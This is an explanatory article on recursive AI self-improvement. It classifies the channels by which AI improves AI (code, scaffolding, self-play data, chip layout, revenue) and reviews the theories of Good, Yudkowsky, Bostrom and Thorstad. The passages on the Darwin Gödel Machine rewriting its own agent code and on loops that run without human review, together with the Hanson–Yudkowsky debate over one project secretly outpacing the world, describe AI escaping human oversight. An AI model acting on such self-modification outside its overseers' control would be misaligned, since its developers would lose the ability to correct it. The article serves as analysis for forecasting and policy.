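# Classification schemes for channels of recursive AI self-improvement

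## The parts of AI development that AI could improve

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps improve AI, and the improved AI is then better at making further improvements. Definitions differ on how much of this an AI must do on its own. For decades the idea was purely theoretical because no system could attempt it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and describe parts of the process as current engineering practice: language models train on data they generated, rewrite the software around them and find algorithms that are then used in the infrastructure for developing AI.

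A channel is a route by which AI work can make AI better, such as training code, training data or chip design. Analysts sort these channels in partly incompatible ways, which affects what forecasters and regulators look for. A forecaster who counts only software will look for different limits to growth than one who also counts chip factories. A regulator who watches for a model that rewrites itself may overlook a company whose model writes the code for the next one.

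### How developers make and run a current AI system

Most general-purpose AI systems today are large language models, or agents built on one. A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its architecture specifies which operations the function runs, in what order, and how information passes between positions in the text. Nearly all current models use some form of the transformer, an architecture from 2017 whose central operation, attention, lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes each token. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the architecture leaves unspecified.

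Training starts from random weights and a very large body of data, mostly text and computer code that people wrote. The training code feeds in a passage and scores the model's predictions with a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the $t$-th of the passage's $T$ tokens. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The code computes which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this on more text, for trillions of tokens. Every part of this process could be improved, including the choice of data, the rule for taking steps, and the kernels, which are small programs that carry out heavy operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip.

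This first stage, pre-training, yields a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on worked examples and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts and the training code shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes likelier. An evaluator is whatever decides that a result or a change is an improvement. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a reward model (a second model that predicts ratings) or a person. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model tries the same task several times, and attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ receives the advantage

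$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The method makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If every attempt scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task, so useful tasks have to be near the limit of what the model can do. Such tasks are expensive to obtain with reliable checks. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that major laboratories were considering budgets above $1 billion a year for them.

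Scaffolding turns a trained model that would answer one prompt and stop into an agent. It includes everything around the model: the prompts, the tools it can call, its memory, and the control code that lets it act, look at the result and act again. Some authors call this the harness. Chen and colleagues regard rewriting scaffolding as the most concrete way an agent can rewrite itself, because scaffolding, unlike the model's weights, is ordinary text and code that the agent can open and edit.

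Running a model also takes computing power, and with more of it a model can do better on a hard problem without any change to its weights. The model can reason at greater length, revise a draft, or produce many candidate answers for an evaluator to choose from. The benefit can extend beyond the original answer, because developers can train a later model on the best results.

AI development runs on specialised chips, either graphics processors or custom designs such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Engineers describe a chip's logic in a hardware language, decide where each block of circuitry goes, and send the design to a factory. All of this needs funding. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that over the last decade computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms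 about 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is the quantity of hardware times how efficiently software uses it. They stress that each factor is uncertain.

### When an improvement becomes a loop

A channel is a feedback loop if its output raises the ability to produce more of the same output. Otherwise it yields a one-off improvement, however large. For example, an AI tool that cuts the cost of training by 1 per cent makes the developer's next model slightly cheaper to train, but this becomes a feedback loop only if the saving makes the tool, or its successor, better at finding further savings.

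A simple model shows why the second step matters so much. If the first gain is $g$ and each gain makes possible another that is $k$ times as large, the total is $g + kg + k^2g + \dots$, which equals $g/(1-k)$ when $k$ is below 1. With a first gain of 1 per cent and $k$ at one half, the total is 2 per cent. At $k = 1$ every round adds as much as the last, and above 1 the rounds grow. The model leaves out that $k$ can fall as the easy improvements run out, and that a round may take days in software or years in hardware. Still, it shows that evidence on $k$ is needed as well as $g$, and most published results give only $g$.

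### Examples in code, scaffolding and training data

Six examples illustrate most of the disagreements among the schemes: AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine, self-play on generated tasks, a company whose model writes most of its code, machine-learned chip layout, and AI revenue spent on chips.

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. A user supplies a working program, marks the blocks that can be changed and writes an evaluation function that returns a score. The agent then runs an evolutionary search. In each round, it takes earlier programs from a database and gives them and their scores to a language model, which proposes an edit. The agent runs the edited program through the evaluator and stores the result for later rounds. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one to generate many proposals and a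 stronger one to generate occasional better ones, and applied the agent to several layers of Google's computing systems.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula for deciding which machine in a data centre should take which job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have capacity, or the reverse, and the spare capacity is then wasted. The team tested the formula in a simulator on historical workloads, then on recent workloads that the search had not seen, before installing it across the fleet. Later measurements showed that it recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also improved a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The search tuned how the kernel cuts a large multiplication into tiles, with running time on real TPUs as the score and half of the input shapes held back for a final test. The kernel became 23 per cent faster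 on average than with the rule that experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. This implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 per cent.

The chip result is weaker and shows little more than that this route to self-improvement exists. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the power or area saved, and they note that downstream design tools independently caught the same redundancy.

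Gemini models helped speed up Gemini's training, which resembles a self-improvement loop, but faster training does not by itself make the next Gemini better at tuning kernels. It does so only if the developer uses the savings for something that helps, such as more experiments. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate, say the turnaround for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve is months, and describe training later base models on AlphaEvolve's results as a natural next step. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool in the design of the next generation of TPUs, with one of its circuits going into the silicon. It also credited the agent with finding better rules for managing cache memory in two days, when earlier human efforts had taken months, and reported that the financial firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one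 of its largest transformer models. These are a company's statements about its own product, and they lack the test details of the 2025 white paper.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, modifies its own scaffolding. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Real systems cannot produce such proofs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. They began with a plain coding agent that had a frozen model (one whose weights never change), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code.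 If the resulting child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The run produced agents that could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace exact strings, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. Benchmark tests served as the evaluator, while the researchers monitored the code changes. Scores rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, which spans several programming languages. The final SWE-bench score is probably somewhat inflated, since it comes from a subset of tasks that the search also used to select its winners. A benchmark that the search did not use is a cleaner test, and the results there were mixed. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score.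 The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0.

Unusually, this experiment provides evidence about $k$. In a control run, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never worked on their own successors. The gains came early and then tapered off, whereas the full system kept improving. This is consistent with better coding agents also being better at rewriting coding agents, which Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption. The loop was still limited, because the model inside it was frozen, the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and was expensive in model use.

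Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for an agent's whole lineage, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system also makes the modification procedure editable.

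In self-play, a model invents tasks and updates its weights by learning to solve them, so the channel of improvement is data. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) names Absolute Zero and R-Zero as forerunners. Absolute Zero generates programming tasks and checks the solutions by running code, while R-Zero generates mathematical questions. SPADE (August 2026) has a wider scope, in that one language model writes entire training environments as Python programs, each with its own rules and scoring, and then learns to act in them.

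The difficulty is to get environments worth learning from. For each environment $e$ the model also writes a hint $h$, and its reward as designer rests on a quantity called regret:

$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e)$$

Regret is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. It is zero when an environment is impossible or the solver has mastered it, because the hint does not raise the score in either case. In the training runs, regret made up 40 per cent of the designer's reward. The other 60 per cent was for environments of medium difficulty, with the full amount given for those that the solver won between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.

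Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model. The largest, with 30 billion weights, improved from an average of 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks not used in training, while the best run on a fixed set of environments reached 53.0. The score rose from 45.0 to 63.3 in one category of procedurally generated mathematics puzzles, but by only about five points on graduate-level science questions and about one point on contest mathematics. During training, the evaluator was code that the model had written itself and that automatic checks had confirmed would run. The researchers used the eight benchmarks as an external check.

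The model also relied on documents written by people, reading new passages from them in each round. Without these passages, its environments became near copies of one another. A measure of diversity was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. The share of generated environments at a useful difficulty rose to about a third over the run. This is some sign of a loop, since the designer seems to have kept pace with the solver, but 400 training steps are too few to show whether that would last.

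A later paper, *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), deals with tasks that a model almost always fails. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, an all-or-nothing score gives every attempt the same mark with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, and the model then learns nothing from them. With 16 attempts at a task that it solves one time in a hundred, that probability is about 85 per cent. The model that writes the tasks therefore carries out each one itself and saves checkpoints along the way, which earn the solver partial credit. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, a 30-billion-weight agent trained this way completed 59.67 per cent of tasks, against 62.65 per cent after training on tasks that people wrote. Another later paper, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), is an early proof of concept that moves self-play into pre-training.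 One model with random starting weights writes programs, and another learns to predict their output. Neither trains on any natural data, yet the learner's predictions on several natural datasets improve steadily as more computing is used.

The fourth example is a whole company, Anthropic, which reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Chen and colleagues repeat this figure but decline to treat the essay it comes from as evidence. In this example, AI changes the training code and tooling for later models. In ordinary software practice, a proposed change is tested and reviewed before it is merged. The figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not any gain in speed or quality. If the model writes most of the code but people still choose which experiments to run, research may speed up by much less than 80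 per cent suggests.

### Examples in chips and money

Before a factory can make a chip, engineers have to decide where its large blocks go. A bad layout means longer wires, more heat and a slower chip. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published "A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" in *Nature*. Their neural network placed blocks on a grid one at a time and, after the last one, received a reward based on estimated wire length and congestion. It trained on many layouts so that it could apply what it learned from one chip to the next. They reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat, in power, performance and area, those that human experts had spent months on. Google used the method for its TPUs.

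Outside researchers contested the result. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that an older search technique, simulated annealing, and a commercial tool often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the reconstruction had left out the prior training on other chips and had used far less computing power. In 2024 Google named the method AlphaChip and said it had contributed layouts to the three latest TPU generations. There is little doubt that the method has produced working layouts, but it is unclear how much better they are than what existing tools would have produced. Even a large advantage would be slow to benefit AI development, because layout is one stage in a design process that, as Novikov and colleagues note, often spans years, and the chip must then be manufactured and installed before any model can train on it.

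In the last example, a company sells access to a model and spends part of the revenue on chips. With more chips it trains a better model and serves more customers, and revenue rises again. Customers act loosely as the evaluator, since they decide whether the improved product is worth paying for. Managers and lenders decide how much of the money goes into hardware. No AI system edits anything, but the pattern fits the definition of a feedback loop at least as well as AlphaEvolve's kernels do.

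The size of the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips is harder to measure. Investment supplies nearly two-fifths of the growth in effective compute, based on the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give, compared on a logarithmic scale because they multiply. But that money includes venture capital, debt and the profits of older businesses such as advertising, and its 2.5-fold yearly rise began before AI products earned much, so the loop cannot have caused most of it. Measuring the loop would require knowing how much of each year's chip spending came from AI revenue, and how much of that revenue the previous round of spending had produced.

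### The questions that divide the schemes

Analysts disagree about which features matter for classifying such cases. The most obvious feature is what changes, which can be code, data, weights, scaffolding, chip designs or the number of chips. AlphaEvolve falls into several categories under this scheme because it edited a scheduler, a kernel and a circuit.

Channels can also be classified by which system improves. In self-modification, a running system changes its own code, weights or scaffolding, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In successor training, an AI system helps design and train a separate, later model but does not itself change, as when a company's model writes the code for the next one. In ecosystem-wide improvement, many AI tools, people and firms together speed up AI progress without any single system improving itself. Examples include Klarna's faster training with Google's agent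 and most of what revenue pays for.

Improvements also differ in depth. An agent can improve its answer to one question, its tools, the weights that produce all its answers, or the procedure it uses to make improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its tools and workflow, and Hyperagents extends this to the improvement procedure.

Loop closure is the degree to which a cycle of improvement runs without human review, and it can vary within a single project. A simulator could score thousands of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules unattended, but engineers had to put one into the data centres. Closure and depth need not rise together, and neither indicates how large an improvement is. SPADE changes a model's weights with almost no human review inside a run, and its measured effect is eight points on a set of benchmarks. Reinvested revenue involves human decisions at every step and changes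 no model directly, but it can pay for the chips on which every other channel depends.

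## Early divisions by Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known early argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument does not divide AI development into channels.

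The steps before Good's conclusion are nearly true by definition, but the conclusion needs an assumption about the size of successive improvements. If the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later one is a tenth the size of the one before, every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total improvement never exceeds about 11 per cent.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing had only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this conflates intelligence with the ability to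 design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

Good's argument has the same problem in a stronger form, because he treats machine design as a single ability. Developing an AI system takes many different skills, as well as experiments, data and chip factories. Good could ignore this because his machine surpasses people at everything, so his argument gives no guidance about an AI that is excellent at tuning kernels but poor at choosing research directions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from Good's argument but applies the term RSI even to cases where people still do almost all of the work.

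### Yudkowsky's five levels

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided the single ability into parts by sorting the causes behind any solved problem into five levels. He admitted that the boundaries between the levels were partly arbitrary. He proposed the levels in blog posts written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts.

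| Level | In a human | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | The programmers, and later perhaps the AI itself |
| Cognitive | Neural circuitry | The AI's basic algorithms |
| Metaknowledge | Methods of discovery, such as science | The same |
| Knowledge | A theory of gravity | The same |
| Object level | Designing a bridge | Any specific task, including the design of a better algorithm |

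Human discoveries feed back into knowledge and metaknowledge, which is why the invention of science sped up later discoveries. But these discoveries have not given scientists better neural circuitry. When some readers replied that brains rewire themselves all the time, Yudkowsky answered that he meant the rules by which brains adapt, which stay the same while individual connections change.

An AI could break this pattern. Yudkowsky's example is a request to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming task, such as writing a chess program. But if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, this object-level work becomes metacognitive work, because the AI can install the new algorithm and then search for its next improvement with a better memory.

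He compared this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total received grows by a fixed amount. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = c \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = c\,y$$

The bond and the interest rate are the same in both cases, and only the connection between output and input differs. Yudkowsky thought that rewriting the cognitive level would add a connection of this kind that human history lacks, and that past growth was therefore a poor guide to what would follow. He distinguished inventing farming and using the surplus to support inventors from rewriting one's own source code.

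He also thought that people underrate the cognitive level because they notice what they know but not the circuitry that makes the knowledge usable. As evidence, he cited early AI programs that showed little intelligence even though researchers had typed in large stores of facts. He also noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, yet its products far exceed a chimpanzee's. These observations suggest that better cognitive algorithms can be very valuable, but they do not show how hard it is to find the next one.

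### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

The levels describe where a change happens. Yudkowsky used other terms to describe how steady effort can produce sudden progress, including three from his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). In a cascade, one advance makes a different one possible. Farming, for example, led to repeated trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing.

In a cycle, the same transformation repeats, with each output becoming the next input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Fermi calculated that $k$ would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so one more layer of the same bricks would make the reaction self-sustaining. With $k$ at 1.0006 the reaction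 doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Insights can set off cascades, but they do not form cycles, because repeating Newton's steps would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

Recursion is when a process improves itself. Both of Yudkowsky's examples stalled. One is an optimising compiler, which translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code, but this normally speeds it up only once. On generous assumptions, a compiler that becomes 20 per cent faster uses the time saved to find further savings. The total gain then rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and levels off at 25, because each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before ($k = 0.2$).

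The other example, EURISKO, was a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked with rules of thumb, some of which could modify other rules and even themselves. EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Its self-modifications then led to fewer and fewer new ones, even though Lenat helped by pruning the rules. By Yudkowsky's account, EURISKO was more recursive than humans are, so recursion is a poor guide to how far an improvement will go.

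Yudkowsky concluded from this that a weak system that rewrites itself will stall, while one strong enough to keep going will accelerate beyond human timescales. Steady growth in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

### From levels to returns

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put less weight on the level at which an improvement occurs and more on the return on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These three uses come closer to a list of channels than the five levels do. He considered larger brains, faster brains and larger populations of minds separately, since the return on one need not match the return on another. *New report*,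 an outline of the paper, mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team called The World, whose many weaker players did not add up to one stronger player.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", $k$ is well below 1 because work $w$ yields an improvement of only $\ln(w)$. With $w$ at 1,000, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting that return raises the figure to 6.915, and another round adds less than 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth, with any single system contributing little. In an "intelligence explosion", $k$ is far above 1 and the returns arrive quickly.

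The condition about speed may be the paper's most useful contribution to a classification of channels. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them $k$ would have been 0.9946, so the reaction grew only as fast as the late neutrons allowed. Had the immediate neutrons alone brought $k$ to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosion likewise needs fast feedback, for instance from an AI that rewrites its software or obtains existing servers without waiting for new chip factories. If software alone has $k$ below 1 and only new chips bring the total above 1, AI progress will accelerate only as fast as factories can be built.

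Yudkowsky offered the evolution of human intelligence as evidence against a fizzle. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, as might be expected if returns diminished steeply. In a footnote he called this "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also faces a serious difficulty, because natural selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the same period, and a steady pace under rising pressure is compatible with diminishing returns. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter, and proposed that each side write down its return curves formally so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

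### Bostrom's formula and the overhangs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, defines optimisation power $O$ as the effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance $R$ as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. The effort can come from the project's staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which the system supplies most of the effort.

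Bostrom divided recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, into three parts according to whether the improvement is to algorithms, content or hardware. Algorithms are the core methods by which a system learns and reasons. Content is what goes into the system beyond those methods, such as a larger body of knowledge. Hardware is the computing power it runs on. The same effort could meet strong resistance in one area and little in another, so overall recalcitrance depends on which area limits the system.

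An overhang is a supply of hardware or content that already exists but that a system cannot yet use. In a hardware overhang, computers are cheap and plentiful, and only a good algorithm is missing. When someone finds it, they can immediately run it at high speed or in thousands of copies. In a content overhang, a system that learns to read well can suddenly absorb a library that people spent centuries writing. In both cases recalcitrance drops sharply when the missing piece arrives, so a long period of slow progress would not rule out a jump.

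However, an overhang can be used only once. It makes the first gain larger but doesn't make later ones easier, unless the system that has absorbed it is also better at AI research. Thorstad doubts that the gain from content would be dramatic, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Developers have also used up much of the content overhang gradually, by training models on trillions of tokens from the start. But the chips that train a large model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends, so each new model has something like a small hardware overhang.

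### What the formula gives

To get a growth curve from the formula, one has to say how $O$ and $R$ change as the system improves. Suppose first that the system does all the work on itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, $O = aI$. If recalcitrance is constant, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{a}{R}\,I \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(t) = I_0\,e^{at/R}$$

This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Now let recalcitrance fall as intelligence rises, $R = b/I$:

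$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{a}{b}\,I^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1-(a/b)\,I_0\,t}$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t = b/(aI_0)$, so growth is hyperbolic: intelligence increases without bound in a finite time. No physical system can follow the curve to its end, but a system that follows it for long enough will change very quickly.

Every system in the table starts at $I = 1$ with growth of 10 per cent a year. The systems differ only in how recalcitrance behaves, and in two of them improvement becomes harder.

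| Recalcitrance | Years to double | Years to quadruple | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to $1/I$ | 5 | 7.5 | 9.99 |
| Constant | 6.9 | 13.9 | 69 |
| Rises in proportion to $\sqrt{I}$ | 8.3 | 20 | 612 |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | 10 | 30 | 9,990 |

The doubling times are fairly close, so a forecaster who saw only the first doubling would have trouble telling the cases apart. The table is also evidence against Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, because a range of diminishing returns produces growth that neither stops nor explodes, although exactly exponential growth requires a precise balance. Whether people would experience this growth as slow depends on the starting rate, which the mathematics does not specify.

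Bostrom's own example combines human and machine effort. He supposed that constant human effort $c$ had been doubling the system's ability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance was falling as $1/I$. At crossover the system contributes as much as the people do. With $x$ as the system's ability relative to its level at crossover,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,x(1+x), \qquad t = \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{2x}{1+x}, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{18\ \text{months}}$$

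The next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and the curve becomes infinite at 18 months. In Bostrom's terms this is a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, and a slow one, which he considered unlikely, lasts decades or centuries.

### Thorstad's objections and the problem of units

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas usually become harder to find. For example, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running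 time can be made negligible but the rest cannot be shortened, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the laws of physics also limit growth.

These are reasons to expect growth to slow at some point, but they do not establish when. Rising recalcitrance also does not by itself prevent an explosion. If a more capable system also earns money for more hardware, its optimisation power could grow as $I^2$, and growth would still be hyperbolic if recalcitrance rose as $\sqrt{I}$. In 2023 the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly argued that economic growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if AI makes it possible to keep adding workers. Thorstad's case leaves room for this reply, since he claims only that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, not that one is impossible.

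Thorstad's most specific objection is to the assumption behind Bostrom's 18-month example. Bostrom had appealed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and to advances in software. Thorstad replies that the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and he infers that recalcitrance was increasing.

That inference depends on the unit of improvement. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is effort per unit of improvement, while the eighteen-fold figure is the increase in effort per doubling, and a late doubling adds far more transistors than an early one. At one doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, or a two-million-fold increase, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Recalcitrance fell by the same factor if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of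 transistors, but it rose eighteen-fold if intelligence rose by an equal step with each doubling. Without a specified measure of intelligence, the same history supports either conclusion.

Thorstad has an argument for the second reading. He reports that computing power grew exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, while performance improved only linearly. It also seems absurd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022 because their transistor counts rose by that factor. But the scales in these comparisons are partly conventional. Chess performance is measured by Elo rating, and every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds.

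Without an agreed unit of intelligence, the formula is close to a definition of recalcitrance, because $R$ is just the effort divided by whatever progress occurred. The formula becomes testable if intelligence stands for something measurable that feeds back into the process, such as the amount of useful AI research a system can do. Later takeoff models move in this direction with the returns parameter, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles.

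### Where trained models do not fit

Both divisions also predate large language models, in which the categories overlap. Bostrom's distinction between algorithms and content suits a program that reads a library and stores what it finds. Training a language model turns data into weights, which hold both facts and the procedures for using them. When the self-play system SPADE generates tasks for a model to learn from, it adds content in Bostrom's sense, but the resulting model is better at solving problems it has not seen.

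Yudkowsky's cognitive level is just as hard to locate. If the weights correspond to the connections in a brain, then training is ordinary learning, and the cognitive level consists of the architecture and the training code. But pre-training starts from random numbers and has to produce abilities that evolution built into the brain before birth, which would put the weights at the cognitive level too. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also hard to place, because it rewrites its own source code, Yudkowsky's standard example of deep self-improvement, but the model that does most of its reasoning stays frozen.

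He had also imagined an AI that understands its own algorithms and can work out which changes will help. He said a program without such understanding would gain much less from rewriting itself and would probably stay inert. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way an engineer reads code, and today's self-improving systems mostly propose changes and test them. Even so, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on software problems this way.

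## What improves: one program, its successor or the whole field

Bostrom's formula has one quantity, $I$, for the intelligence of "the system", which assumes there is a single system to measure. This assumption fits self-modification, in which the program that starts the process, often called the "seed", is also the one that improves. It fits successor training less well, because the improvement appears in a different model from the one that did the work. In ecosystem-wide improvement, there is no obvious system to measure.

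Improvement in one program, its successor or the whole field can meet the definition of RSI, and a forecaster who looked only at a chart of AI capability might be unable to tell which was happening. The three differ in who ends up with the improved AI and who could stop the process. Yudkowsky and Hanson spent much of their 2008 debate on who would end up with the improved AI.

### The 2008 debate about a local explosion

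Hanson and Yudkowsky both took the possibility of a large speed-up seriously. Hanson thought past trends were a reason to watch for a transition in the next century to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that the speed-up would be local, with one project going from unnoticed to stronger than the rest of the world mainly through its own efforts.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. In his terms, one kind of tool aids another when people use it to improve the other. If toolmakers use lathes to make better drills and drills to make better lathes, the two can improve together. UberTool finds a set of tools with unusually short and strong loops of this kind. It keeps its main improvements secret and works only on tools that help its own tool developers, until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked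 what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. He said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools were decades ahead of their time, yet they don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones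 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best of several competitors gets ahead. A lead grows when earlier wins bring in more resources, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks out and when competitors share standards. Trade also shrinks it, because a winning firm's suppliers share in its gains. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. He thought that recursivity and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team, whose software never changed its programmers' brains, had not.

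By the end of the debate, Hanson had traced the disagreement to the distinction between architecture and content. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, while its content is the many small features that developers can add or swap separately. The whole AI sector might grow very quickly if developers mostly follow common architectural standards, share content and sell to real customers, and if AIs improve mainly by accumulating content. But it is hard to see how one project could then get far ahead of the others. To do so, Hanson thought, it would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights that nobody else had.

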